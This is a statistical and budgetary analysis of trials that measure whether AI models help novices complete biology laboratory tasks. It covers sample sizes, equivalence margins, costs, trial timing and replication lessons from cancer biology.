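A pilot is well suited to showing where a task is difficult. At Los Alamos, nine attempts failed across both rounds, eight of them on day two. Nobody who passed day two failed on day three. Planners of a larger trial could use these results to decide where to place intermediate measurements.

A pilot can also reveal a task that is too easy. The Los Alamos team found that most people without AI could complete its protocol, though it cautions that staff had helped those who were stuck. It recommends tasks that few or none of the control group can finish, and suggests making them harder with time limits, missing reagents or mislabeled samples.

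Choosing a hard task reduces the sample size needed only if AI enables many people to succeed. With a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, distinguishing success rates of 0% and 20% takes about 25 people per arm, compared with about 75 for 40% and 60%. But in the 153-person trial, only five people in the Internet arm and four in the LLM arm finished the core sequence. A pilot of a hard task should therefore also include people who have the models, to check that enough of them succeed.

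### Planning a trial from a pilot's results

The Los Alamos results show how unreliable a pilot's effect size is as the basis for a power calculation. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the sample-size formula gives 16 people per arm from the first-attempt results, 62 from the results after two attempts, and 75 from the proinsulin results, although all three sets of results come from the same ten people.

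Suppose a team chose 16 participants per arm because the first attempts looked promising. If the true success rates were 20% and 40%, the trial would have about 35% power to detect the difference.

Chance alone would often mislead the team in this way. If AI raised the success rate from 20% to 40%, the expected gap in a pilot with five people per arm would be one person. Only 28% of such pilots would show exactly that gap, while 37% would show a gap at least twice as large and 36% would show no gap or a lead for the Internet arm. Sponsors are more likely to pay for a full trial after an encouraging pilot, so the effect estimates used to plan full trials will tend to be too large, as statistically significant results from small studies tend to be.

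The pilot's control rate is almost as uncertain. One success in five is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 62%. Detecting a doubling takes about 340 people per arm if the true control rate is 5%, but 16 if it is 40%.

Planners can avoid part of the problem by setting the effect size to the smallest uplift that would change a decision. They still need to estimate the control group's success rate, and a large enough pilot can help with that. Hong and colleagues found the protocols much harder than their pilot testing had suggested, and they propose larger pilots, or longer trials that give participants more time to finish.

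A pilot to check the control success rate needs no LLM arm. Estimating a rate of about 20% to within 10 points either way takes roughly 60 people, nearly as many as the 76 in the 2025 trial's Internet arm. Finding out that an assumed rate is badly wrong takes fewer. Planners who assume 20% could test 30 people without AI and treat three or fewer successes as a warning. That result would occur about 94% of the time if the true rate were 5%, and about 12% of the time if it were 20%.

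## What a replication of a given size could detect

The 2025 trial was planned assuming that 18.8% of novices would finish the core sequence without AI, but only 6.6% did. Anyone planning a replication can start from the lower figure. At that rate, a trial needs far more people to detect a doubling of the success rate, but fewer to detect a rise of a fixed number of percentage points.

### How many participants each effect requires

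The table uses the sample-size formula given earlier, a control rate of 6.6% and a one-sided 5% test.

| True effect | Success rate in the LLM arm | People per arm, 80% power | People per arm, 90% power | People per arm, 80% power, Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42-fold increase | 9.4% | about 1,180 | about 1,630 | about 1,250 |
| Twofold increase | 13.2% | 250 | 346 | about 280 |
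| Threefold increase | 19.8% | 78 | 108 | about 95 |
| Rise of 15 points | 21.6% | 64 | 88 | about 78 |

Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.42-fold increase for a "typical" laboratory task, which serves here as an example of a modest uplift. Detecting an increase of that size would take about 2,360 participants across both arms, more than 15 times as many as the 2025 trial enrolled.

The formula underestimates the required sample size when few people succeed, so the last column adds a continuity correction, a standard adjustment that approximates the sample size needed for Fisher's exact test. A replication with the same endpoint would need that test for the same reason the 2025 trial did. The correction raises the required sample size by about 12% for a doubling and about 20% for the two larger effects.

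These figures depend heavily on the control rate. If 18.8% of the Internet arm had succeeded, as planned, a trial could have detected a doubling with about 68 people per arm instead of 250. The true control rate could be as low as 3%, which would require about 590 people per arm to detect a doubling, or as high as 14%, which would require about 100.

A rise measured in points, by contrast, takes more people to detect when the control rate is higher. Detecting a rise of 15 points takes 64 people per arm at a control rate of 6.6%, but about 103 at 18.8%, because success counts vary more by chance as the rates approach 50%. A trial could therefore be too small to detect its target ratio if the task is harder than expected, or its target difference in points if the task is easier.

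### A rerun with 76 people per arm

The next table shows how often a repeat of Active Site's trial with 76 people in each arm would reach significance for several true effects. The last column gives the average factor by which significant results would overstate the true rise.

| True effect | Chance of significance, by the formula | Chance with Fisher's exact test | Average overstatement when significant |
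|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42-fold (6.6% to 9.4%) | 16% | about 9% | 3.4 times |
| Twofold (6.6% to 13.2%) | 39% | about 29% | 1.7 times |
| Threefold (6.6% to 19.8%) | 79% | about 71% | 1.1 times |
| 15 points (6.6% to 21.6%) | 86% | about 80% | 1.1 times |
| Cell culture alone (55.3% to 68.8%) | 54% | about 47% | 1.4 times |

The formula gives such a rerun a minimum detectable effect of about 13 percentage points, which would triple the success rate. A trial with 25 people per arm could reliably detect only a fivefold or larger increase, to about 33% or more. With 150 people per arm, the smallest reliably detectable increase would still be about 2.4-fold.

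If the models doubled the success rate, a rerun analyzed with Fisher's test would miss the effect about 71% of the time, and two such reruns would both miss it about half the time. A non-significant rerun would therefore be only weak evidence against a doubling, since it would occur about 98% of the time if AI had no effect and about 71% if AI doubled the success rate. Someone who initially thought those two possibilities equally likely should raise their probability of no effect only from 50% to about 58%.

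A significant result would be much more informative, because it is about 14 times as likely if AI doubles the success rate as if AI has no effect. A non-significant result would also be fairly good evidence against a 15-point rise, because a rerun would miss a rise that large only about one time in five.

Even with cell culture as the primary endpoint, a replication the size of the 2025 trial would reach significance only about half the time if the true uplift were the 13.6 points observed then. Reaching 80% power would take about 155 people per arm, or more if the true uplift is smaller.

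### Why significant results from small trials are too large

A small trial can reach significance only if the observed effect is large. With 76 and 77 people in the arms, Fisher's test requires at least five more successes in the LLM arm than in the Internet arm, a gap of about 6.5 points, and usually more. If the true effect is a 1.42-fold increase, or 2.8 points, every significant result must overstate it at least twofold. The average significant result would then show a rise of 9 to 10 points.

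In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this average overstatement the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error. They also define a Type S (sign) error, a significant result in the wrong direction. They calculate an exaggeration ratio of only 1.12 for a two-sided test with 80% power. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and sign errors become common when it falls below about 10%. A one-sided test for uplift cannot produce a significant result in the wrong direction if the models help, so exaggeration is the main concern here.

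Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had girls 56% of the time and other parents 48%, a statistically significant difference. Other research suggests that real differences in the sex ratio are rarely more than a point or two, and Gelman and Carlin expected this one to be well under one point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result from a survey of that size would overstate it about eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. A sample of 3,000 people can therefore be too small to study a small effect.

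Lakens and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, argue that these statistics do not help researchers design studies or interpret results. They would test whether an effect exceeds a stated minimum instead of estimating errors of sign. To warn readers about inflated results, they prefer either an estimate adjusted for bias or the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that would have been significant. The critical effect size can be calculated without guessing the true effect. For the 2025 trial, it was a rise of about 10 points, so the trial could not have reported a smaller rise as significant. Both approaches lead to the same warning, that significant results from small uplift trials may be inflated.

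Exaggeration also affects the next trial, because researchers often base a replication's sample size on the effect observed in the original study. Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, assumes that journals publish only significant results and calculates that replications planned for 80% power actually have about 51% if the original studies had 50% power. Even if every original study had 80% power, one in five of these replications would have less than 50%.

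An uplift replication could easily be too small if its sample size were based on the cell culture results. Detecting the 13.6-point difference with 80% power would take 155 people per arm, and detecting the 17.2-point difference among regular attenders would take only 83. If the true uplift were half of 13.6 points, a trial with 155 people per arm would have about 33% power, and reaching 80% would take about 650 per arm.

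### Showing that the uplift is small

A replication might aim to show that AI gives novices little help. That requires a different kind of test.

An ordinary test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that AI has no effect. An equivalence test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the effect is at least as large as the equivalence margin, and researchers claim that the effect is negligible only if they do. The equivalence test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a large positive effect and one against a large negative effect, so the confidence interval that must fit inside the margin is a 90% interval.

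For uplift, the important question is usually whether the rise could be large, so only the upper end of the interval matters. If AI truly has no effect, the number of people needed is

n per arm = (z_alpha + z_beta)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

where p is the success rate in both arms. With p at 6.6%, a margin of 10 points and 80% power, this gives 6.18 × 0.123 / 0.01, or about 76.

The required sample size rises steeply if AI has a small real effect, because the true value is then closer to the margin. The last column of the next table assumes a true 1.42-fold increase, or 2.8 points.

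| Rise to exclude | People per arm if AI has no effect | People per arm if AI has a 1.42-fold effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 34 | 61 |
| 10 points | 76 | about 174 |
| 6.6 points | 175 | about 620 |
| 5 points | 305 | about 1,830 |

The figures in the top row are too optimistic, because with 34 people per arm researchers would expect only two successes in each, too few for the formula to be reliable. The figures also cover only ruling out a rise. A full equivalence test with a 5-point margin must also rule out a fall of 5 points, and would take about 420 people per arm instead of 305. A 10-point margin doesn't require this extra test, because a success rate of 6.6% cannot fall by 10 points.

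The 2025 trial does well by this standard. Recalculated at the 90% level, its confidence interval for the risk difference has an upper limit of about +5.4 points, so the data exclude a rise of 6.6 points. This was partly luck, because the LLM arm happened to do slightly worse than the Internet arm. If AI truly has no effect, a rerun of the same size would exclude a rise of 6.6 points only about half the time. Hong and colleagues also did not set an equivalence margin beforehand, so anyone who picks 6.6 points now does so after seeing the results.

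A trial that excludes a rise of 6.6 points has not necessarily excluded a doubling. The two are equal only if the true control rate is exactly 6.6%, and the 2025 trial did not measure that rate precisely. A direct test of the ratio has to allow for this uncertainty, and the trial's 90% interval for the ratio still includes 2. Excluding a doubling as a ratio would take roughly 360 to 440 people per arm, depending on the method, compared with 175 to exclude a 6.6-point rise. A replication's planners should therefore say whether the margin is a number of points or a ratio.

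Simonsohn's *Small telescopes* (2015) provides a way to choose the margin when the original study found an effect and the replication did not. The method tests whether the replication's results are consistent with an effect large enough for the original study to have detected. The name comes from an analogy with astronomy. If someone claims to have seen a planet through a small telescope, and a much better telescope shows nothing there, the planet might still exist, but the original observer could not have seen it.

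Under this method, a replication with a wide confidence interval is uninformative rather than a failure to replicate. Simonsohn calculates that a replication needs 2.5 times the original sample for 80% power to show that an effect is undetectably small, whatever the original study's design or power. If a trial with 76 people per arm reported a significant uplift, the replication would therefore need about 190 per arm. By the formula above, a trial of that size could exclude a rise of about 6.3 points if AI had no effect.

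The rule is less useful for replicating the 2025 trial, which did not find an effect. It also sets the margin by what the original study could detect, which may have little to do with how much uplift would be dangerous.

### When two trials disagree

Suppose a rerun of the 2025 trial finds 5 successes among 76 people in the Internet arm and 13 among 77 in the LLM arm. The LLM arm does significantly better (P = 0.041), whereas in the original trial it did slightly worse and the difference was not significant. Many people would say that the two trials contradict each other.

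These results would not clearly show that the two trials measured different effects. The original estimate was −1.4 points and the new one would be +10.3, a gap of 11.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −1 to +24 points, and a two-sided test gives P = 0.07. Comparing risk ratios instead gives P of about 0.15. Both trials could have measured the same modest uplift, with chance lowering one estimate and raising the other.

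The gap between the two trials' estimates is so uncertain because it contains the random error of both. If the trials are the same size, the variance of the gap is about twice the variance of either estimate, so each trial would have to be twice as large to estimate the gap as precisely as one trial of the original size estimates its effect.

Hedges and Schauer (2019), in *More Than One Replication Study Is Needed for Unambiguous Tests of Replication*, calculate how often a test would detect a disagreement between an original study and its replication. The test divides the squared difference between the two estimates by the sum of their variances. In their example, the two studies are the same size, and the effect is real in the original but zero in the replication, which is about as clear a disagreement as a replication could find short of a reversal. If the original study had 80% power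 to detect its effect, the test would detect the disagreement only 51% of the time. With 90% power, this would rise to 63%, and the original would need 98% power for the test to reach 80%.

A larger replication helps only up to a point, because it cannot reduce the error in the original study. Hedges and Schauer show that a test for a difference between the two studies' effects can never have more power than the original study had. Its power is lower when the effects differ only partly. If the original had 80% power and the replication's true effect were half as large, even an infinitely large replication would detect the difference only 29% of the time.

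The 2025 trial limits any rerun in the same way. The following figures assume that AI had no true effect in 2025, that the control rate is 6.6% in both trials, and that researchers use a one-sided test for a larger effect in the rerun. If the true rise in the rerun were 15 points, about 115 people per arm would give an 80% chance of showing that the two trials differ, compared with 64 per arm to show that AI helps in the rerun. If the true rise were 10 points, even an unlimited number of people would only just give an 80% chance of showing that the trials differ. If AI doubled novices' success rate, an unlimited number would establish the doubling but give only about a 50% chance of showing a difference from the 2025 result.

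Showing that two studies agree is even harder. Hedges and Schauer consider a test whose null hypothesis is that the studies disagree, so rejecting it is evidence that they agree. If the original study has 80% power and the replication is the same size, this test has at most about 32% power, even if the two true effects are identical. Doubling the size of the replication still leaves the test's power below 50%. They conclude that a single replication usually cannot settle whether a result replicates, unless both studies have unusually high power.

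This problem comes more from asking "did it replicate?" than from the trials. A rerun can show clearly whether AI helps novices today but leave it unclear whether its result agrees with the earlier trial's. Decisions about safeguards normally depend on whether AI helps novices today.

### Which effect is worth detecting

Whether 76 people per arm is enough depends mainly on how large an effect matters. If the threshold is a 15-point rise, a rerun of that size would usually give an answer. By the normal approximation, it would exclude a 15-point rise about 98% of the time if AI had no effect, and find a significant uplift about 86% of the time if the rise were really 15 points. If the threshold is a doubling, which is a rise of 6.6 points, the same trial would exclude it about 50% of the time if AI had no effect, and find a significant uplift about 39% of the time if the doubling were real.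 In the remaining cases, the result would usually be inconclusive.

The 15-point figure is Righetti's example from his METR post. He argues that people could now interpret such a result because the 2025 trial established a baseline for novices' ability. He does not propose 15 points as a threshold for action or explain why a smaller rise would be harmless. A replication's planners would be wrong to adopt the figure simply because an affordable trial could detect a rise of that size.

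Hong and colleagues write that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices, citing a May 2025 Frontier Model Forum brief on biosafety thresholds. Companies tend to describe their thresholds in words, such as Anthropic's concern that Claude Opus 4 might help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. To calculate a sample size from such a standard, someone has to decide how many more novices would need to succeed, and at which tasks, for the help to count.

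The choice of effect size to detect depends partly on the threat. If many people might attempt the work, a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% could justify stronger safeguards, but a trial designed to detect a 15-point rise would miss that doubling more than half the time.

Small ratios could also matter because they may multiply across steps. If AI raised the chance of success 1.42-fold at each of three independent steps, the chance of completing all three would rise almost threefold. The 2025 data give little support to this, since the pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32-fold, though with a wide interval. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so nobody knows how uplift on its tasks would translate to a whole project.

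Statisticians usually recommend designing a trial to detect the smallest effect that would change a decision. Gelman and Carlin warn that such a trial can still be too small, because the effect that matters may be larger than the true effect. If the threshold is 15 points and the true uplift is 5, a trial designed to detect 15 will probably find nothing significant. That outcome is acceptable if a 5-point uplift would not change anyone's decision and the researchers conclude only that the uplift is below 15 points, but they would be wrong to conclude that AI does not help.

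The median forecast for 2030 is 11% success in the LLM arm, 4.4 points above a control rate of 6.6%. Detecting that difference would take about 510 people per arm. If the forecast is right, trials of the present size will keep showing no significant uplift for the rest of the decade, even though LLMs would raise novices' chances of success by two-thirds.

Planners could therefore report two sample sizes, one for detecting the effect that matters and one for excluding it. The formulas give 64 and 34 people per arm for a 15-point rise, and 250 and 175 for a doubling, treated as a rise of 6.6 points. The larger number in each pair should determine the size of the trial. If the funders cannot afford a trial that large, they will know before it starts that a smaller one may well be inconclusive.

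### Newer models change the question

All of these calculations treat the true effect as fixed. That is often reasonable in a medical replication, because the drug is the same, but the treatment in an uplift trial is a set of AI models, which change quickly. Righetti notes that four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running.

A rerun with current models would test whether AI helps novices now, but it would not directly test whether the 2025 estimate was correct. A large uplift could mean that the newer models are better, that participants have become better at using AI, or that the 2025 trial missed an uplift that already existed. Chance could also explain part of the difference. Finding no uplift would be weak evidence that the 2025 models gave none either, and only if the newer models are at least as helpful.

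There are two reasons to expect the effect to change. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology-specific tools, such as Biomni Lab, that make fewer errors in sequence analysis. Such errors held back the LLM arm at molecular cloning, so fixing them could raise the completion rate for the whole core sequence. Hong and colleagues also expect people to become more familiar with LLMs, which could increase uplift even without better models.

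The cleanest way to separate these explanations is a trial with three arms: internet only, internet plus the 2025 models, and internet plus current models. With random assignment, the two LLM arms would differ only in their models and by chance. Researchers could compare the older-model arm with the 2025 results and the newer-model arm with the internet-only arm. The trial would require the companies to keep the older models available, and comparing the two LLM arms would take as many people as any other comparison. If the older models gave a 6.6% success rate and the newer ones doubled it, detecting the difference would take 250 people in each LLM arm.

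In a footnote to his post, Righetti suggests another design, a "continuous" trial, for periods when companies need constant evidence. Researchers could keep recruiting participants and measure their performance as new models come out. Each model would have fewer users than in a single large trial, so the estimate of its uplift would be less precise. However, the control group would keep growing, and researchers could see whether uplift was rising over time.

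A replication's planners should state in advance whether they want to check the 2025 estimate or measure current risk. Checking the estimate requires the 2025 models, tasks and success criteria, including the lowered threshold for virus production. To measure current risk, they should use current models and can improve the tasks, but a difference from the 2025 result would then be weak evidence about whether that trial was right.

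## What the trials cost in money and time

A trial needs about 500 people to reliably detect a doubling of novices' success rate. That is more than three times as many as Active Site enrolled in 2025. Whether funders can afford such a trial depends on what each additional participant costs, which can be estimated only roughly from public records.

Righetti, in his post for METR, reports that the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, although participants spent only eight weeks in the laboratory. The average cost was about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants, or about $80 per hour of scheduled laboratory time. Only nine participants completed the core sequence, which was the primary endpoint, so the trial cost about $211,000 per success.

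### Where the money went

Nobody appears to have published an itemized budget, but some of the larger costs can be estimated. Hong and colleagues scheduled 156 hours per participant and paid by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. Mercor's 2025 recruitment notice for the trial, *Hands-On Biology Wet Lab Assistant Study*, listed pay of $333.33 a week plus a $1,000 bonus. Over eight weeks, that comes to about $3,700 per person, or at most about $560,000 for 153 people, which is about 30% of the total.

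Staff were another large cost. Active Site has advertised for a research associate at $65,000 to $80,000 a year to run pilot experiments, prepare DNA and cells for participants, test their samples and help supervise sessions. If the four people on the 2025 team had each earned $80,000, a year of their work would have cost $320,000 before benefits.

That leaves roughly $1 million for everything else. The trial needed a fully equipped laboratory with a separate space for each arm, and both spaces ran a morning and an afternoon shift. The team supplied the laptop and phone that each participant used. Participants could make unlimited attempts, so the bills for materials and testing were unpredictable. In the cloning task, for example, a participant could send up to eight samples a day for DNA sequencing. The AI models were probably a minor expense, since even the heaviest user went through only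 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in eight weeks.

Some costs came from blinding and oversight. To keep the scoring blind, the team needed two sample couriers, an independent statistician and a three-member committee that ruled on attendance. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the protocol and every amendment, and safety officers supervised the laboratory throughout. An advisory board considered whether publishing the results would be dangerous.

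Another team might pay more for the same trial. Hong and colleagues thank about ten companies, including a sequencing provider and a laboratory landlord, for help with recruitment, space, equipment and daily operations, but do not say whether any gave discounts or donated services.

### Budgets for other studies

No other wet-lab uplift trial appears to have a published budget. The Los Alamos pilot drew on the laboratory's internal research fund, but its team did not report the amount. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have not given costs for their studies either. Recruitment notices do show what participants earn:

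| Study | Participants | Time | Approximate pay per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site trial, 2025 | Novices | 8 weeks, 4 hours a day | $3,700 |
| Active Site rounds, summer and autumn 2026 | Novices | 8 weeks, 4 hours a day | $4,400 to $6,600 |
| Panoplia Laboratories round, January and February | Not stated | 6 weeks, 5 hours a day | $5,500 |
| Active Site DNA assembly project, autumn 2026 | People with cloning experience | 12 or 16 weeks, 4 hours a day | $9,200 to $11,600 |
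| Mercor study of written protocols | Science graduates without laboratory experience | 16 hours over 2 days | $640 |

The 2026 novice figures come from Active Site's *Humanities Research Fellow* and *Research Protocol Technician*, which both list $26.25 an hour and a bonus of $230 to $2,400. The six-week figure comes from Panoplia Laboratories' *Molecular Biology Technician*, and the DNA assembly figure comes from Active Site's *Molecular Biology Associate*. The last row comes from Mercor's *STEM Uplift Trials*, which recruited for a study where participants wrote protocols at home.

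A novice in a 2026 wet-lab round costs about seven to ten times as much in pay alone as a participant in the written study. People with laboratory experience cost roughly twice as much as novices, partly because their project lasts longer. The higher cost matters because Righetti wants future trials to test whether AI helps teams of experts. He expects those trials to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

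Righetti argues that $1.9 million is reasonable because leading biology benchmarks cost about as much. He estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, and gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. The LAB-Bench figure closely matches a $2,946,250 grant that Open Philanthropy describes in *FutureHouse Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*. That grant supported two years of work on benchmarks, so it may have covered more than LAB-Bench.

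Developers can also run a benchmark cheaply on every new model, whereas an uplift trial needs new participants each time. Righetti replies that models now beat most benchmarks within months, after which developers can no longer use those benchmarks to rule out risk. That is a fair point about ruling out risk, but trials are still expensive to repeat. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) describes a $37,000 grant for a study of how a group of experts performs on the virology test. At the 2025 average cost per participant, $37,000 would pay for three participants in a wet-lab trial.

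### What a larger trial would cost

The simplest estimate for a larger trial is the 2025 average cost per participant times the number of participants, or about $6.2 million for 500 people. This probably overstates the cost, because a team does not have to redesign the tasks or seek separate ethics approval for every participant.

Righetti writes that "most costs are fixed" but does not give a percentage. Participant pay rises with every person enrolled, so if it was about 30% of the 2025 budget, at most about 70% of the budget was fixed. The last column of the next table assumes exactly 70%, which gives a fixed cost of $1.33 million plus about $3,700 per participant. These figures are only illustrative.

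| Aim of the trial (80% power) | People in both arms | Cost proportional to enrollment | 70% of the 2025 cost fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise of 15 points | 128 | $1.6 million | $1.8 million |
| Exclude a rise of 6.6 points, if AI has no effect | 350 | $4.3 million | $2.6 million |
| Detect a doubling | 500 | $6.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Detect the rise to 11% that forecasters expect by 2030 | 1,020 | $12.7 million | $5.1 million |
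| Detect a 1.42-fold increase | 2,360 | $29.3 million | $10.1 million |

If only half of the 2025 cost was fixed, a trial of 500 people would cost about $4.1 million. Fisher's exact test needs about 560 people to detect a doubling, so using it would raise the two estimates in that row to $7.0 million and $3.4 million.

The figures in the last column are probably too low for large trials, because they include only pay for each extra participant. Each person also uses bench space, materials, testing and supervision. Pay has also risen. At the 2026 rates, paying 500 novices would cost $2.2 million to $3.3 million, more than the entire 2025 trial cost.

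Righetti's example of a fixed cost is that once a team has recruited participants, it can easily give them another AI model. Adding a model this way does not show how much that model helps on its own. Participants in the 2025 LLM arm switched freely between models from three companies, with about 42% of tokens going through OpenAI's models, 33% through Google's and 26% through Anthropic's. The trial could therefore only estimate the uplift from all of them together. To compare models, a team needs a separate arm for each one, and most of the cost of an arm comes from the additional participants.

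Some of the 2025 spending paid for work that nobody has to repeat, since Active Site has already designed the tasks, written the analysis code and learned how to run the trial. Righetti thinks future teams can work faster without losing rigor. A rerun with the same tasks and number of people might therefore cost less than $1.9 million, but no published figure confirms this.

### Whether money is the main obstacle

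Righetti writes that the main barrier to more trials is talent, especially excellent operations staff, and "not cost". He wants funders to pool their efforts and build dedicated teams. Trials need people who can, for instance, teach novices to get good answers from new models and search hundreds of pages of chat records for bad advice. Righetti has firsthand knowledge because he helped run the 2025 trial, but his post also advertises Active Site's vacancies, so he has an interest in seeing such teams grow.

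In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos team objects to formal tests because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. It also calls uplift measurement "expensive and time-consuming", and expects that finding a task both realistic and hard enough for the control group would take an "immense investment" in trying out protocols on volunteers.

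The 2025 trial supports Righetti's view on measurement, because Active Site scored 153 people objectively. It also supports the Los Alamos team's view on task selection. A core sequence that more people could finish would have made the trial far more informative for the same $1.9 million, and good operations staff cannot fix a badly chosen task once a trial is under way.

The Los Alamos team wants staff to watch every participant at all times, ideally with several observers taking independent notes. One observer per participant for 156 hours would cost about $4,900 to $6,000 at the salaries Active Site advertises. Two would add $9,800 to $12,000 per participant, nearly doubling the 2025 average of $12,400. Almost all of this cost would rise with the number of participants, so a trial designed this way would be much more expensive to enlarge.

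Righetti is probably right about trials the size of the 2025 one. Active Site advertised two eight-week novice rounds in 2026, which suggests that an experienced team can repeat the work quickly. A trial that could detect a doubling would cost between $3 million and $7 million, so money is a serious obstacle there too. Active Site writes that repeating large experiments takes sustained resources.

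### How quickly results go out of date

A larger budget can pay for more participants, but the models may change before the trial ends. Four new frontier models came out during the 2025 trial. Hong and colleagues added two of them, but participants had GPT-5 for only the last 12 of 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five. The result therefore mostly reflects models available in June 2025.

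The paper is dated February 18, 2026, about six months after the last session on August 22, 2025. That gap was longer than the trial itself. By the time the paper came out, the models that participants had started with were almost eight months out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

A larger sample lengthens the delay unless the laboratory grows too. In 2025, each shift had about 38 people in each of the two spaces, so the site could handle about 150 people per round. Enrolling 500 would take four rounds. Active Site's two 2026 rounds began 90 days apart, and at that pace the fourth would end about eleven months after the first began. Enrolling the 2,360 people needed to detect a 1.42-fold increase would take 16 rounds and almost four years.

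Spreading a trial over several rounds also weakens the argument that most costs are fixed, because the team's salaries and the laboratory's rent continue until the trial ends. Running all participants at once avoids this but requires more than three times the bench space.

### Trials every six months

Righetti does not think companies should run a trial for every release, because they usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its deployment, and even a perfectly prepared trial takes longer. He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first and more later. These would show whether the quick benchmarks that companies run on each model in the meantime still predict real laboratory performance well.

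The proposal depends on companies being able to reverse a release decision. A company that controls access to a model can tighten the safeguards if a later trial shows a large uplift. Righetti accepts that this might mean a few months of higher risk, which he considers tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He acknowledges that the argument fails for irreversible releases, which would include models whose weights anyone can download. It also fails if the stakes are too high or the gap between trials is too long.

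Running trials more often helps little if each one takes half a year to publish. With a new trial every six months and the 2025 delay, the models in the latest public result would always be about eight to fourteen months old. If teams published a month after the last session, the models would be about three to nine months old. Faster reporting would probably cost much less than additional trials.

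Each trial would also need to be large enough to detect the uplift that matters. Two trials a year with 153 people each would cost up to $3.8 million, and each could detect a 15-point rise but would usually miss a doubling. Two trials a year with 500 people each would cost between $6.4 million and $12.4 million. Frequent trials of the 2025 size are sensible if the uplift that matters is around 15 points. If it is a doubling, the trials would need a larger laboratory to produce results before the models change.

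Active Site may already be working at close to the proposed pace. Its summer 2026 round was due to end on August 21, and the next was due to start on September 24. MATS, a fellowship program for AI safety researchers, mentions a forthcoming dataset from a new 2026 novice study in its project listing *Active Site*, but no results appear to be public yet. According to both recruitment notices, participants will work alongside about 40 others. That could mean about 40 people in the whole trial, or 40 per room in a trial as large as the one in 2025. If it means 40 in total, the smallest rise each round could reliably detect would be from 6.6% to about 37%.

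The summer notice was for people with humanities or other non-science backgrounds, while the autumn one was open to graduates in any subject, including biology. Active Site may have posted other notices for the summer round, so the mix of participants may not have changed, but if it did, the control rate could change too. To track uplift over time, a team has to recruit similar people and pay them similarly each time.

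Continuous enrollment, Righetti's other suggestion, would avoid some of the cost of stopping and restarting, because the staff would stay together. But each participant needs eight weeks, during which several new models may come out. If participants switch to each new model, nobody can tell which one helped them, and if they keep the one they started with, it may be outdated by the time they finish. At the 2025 capacity, it would still take about eleven months to put 250 people in an LLM arm.

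Active Site is considering a cheaper way to test new models. A possible project listed by MATS would use records of real participants to build a computer simulation of the laboratory, which researchers could run on each model as soon as it comes out. The Los Alamos team similarly proposed turning large trials into reusable tests. A simulation could give results in days, but its accuracy would depend on how people behaved with older models, so researchers would still need regular trials with real participants to check it.

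## What replication projects in other fields found

No replication of the 2025 wet-lab trial appears to be public yet, but researchers in other fields have repeated dozens of laboratory experiments, and METR has run one of its trials of AI assistance twice. These projects show how often replications are finished, how their results tend to compare with the originals, and what researchers do with results they can't interpret.

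### Cancer biology: 193 experiments planned, 50 completed

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. It completed 50 experiments, from 23 of the papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes the stages at which the rest were dropped.

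| Stage | Experiments remaining | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for replication | 193 | n/a |
| Still in the project after contact with the original researchers | 110 | 83 |
| In a plan submitted for peer review | 97 | 13 |
| In an accepted plan | 87 | 10 |
| Laboratory work started | 76 | 11 |
| Completed | 50 | 26 |

Most of the dropped experiments were dropped before any laboratory work began. None of the 193 experiments had a published description complete enough for the team to write a protocol without asking questions. The team needed the original data to choose sample sizes, but the data were public for only four experiments, and for 68% the original researchers shared no data. For 61 experiments they gave no help or never replied. One group agreed to share a plasmid, but the two sides still had no legal agreement after more than a year, so the replication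 team rebuilt the plasmid itself. The team also gave up some workable experiments to finish others that were further along.

Peer reviewers had approved every protocol before work began, yet 51 of the 76 experiments that started needed changes, and the team made all the necessary changes in only 21. One experiment required at least 80% of the cancer cells to carry an added gene. The team never reached that level, even with new cells and advice from the original researchers, and stopped before testing the original claim. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* covers 11 papers whose replications the team did not fully finish. For four of them, laboratory work began but produced no results.

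The process took 197 weeks on average, or nearly four years. Laboratory work took 90 of those weeks, and planning, peer review, analysis and writing took the other 107. The final cost was about $53,000 per experiment. If that figure refers to the 50 completed experiments, the total was about $2.7 million, compared with $1.9 million for the 2025 uplift trial.

### How the cancer results compared with the originals

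The 50 experiments produced 158 effects that the team could compare with the original papers. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports them as standardized mean differences, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Among 97 positive effects with numerical results, the median fell from 2.96 in the original experiments to 0.43 in the replications, a drop of 85%. The replication found a smaller effect in 94 of the 97 cases, when about half would be expected if the original estimates had been accurate.

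The share of successful replications depends on the definition of success.

| Criterion | Positive effects that met it |
|---|---|
| Replication effect in the same direction as the original | 80 of 101 (79%) |
| Replication estimate inside the original's 95% prediction interval | 56 of 97 (58%) |
| Replication significant and in the same direction | 42 of 97 (43%) |
| Replication estimate inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 42 of 97 (43%) |
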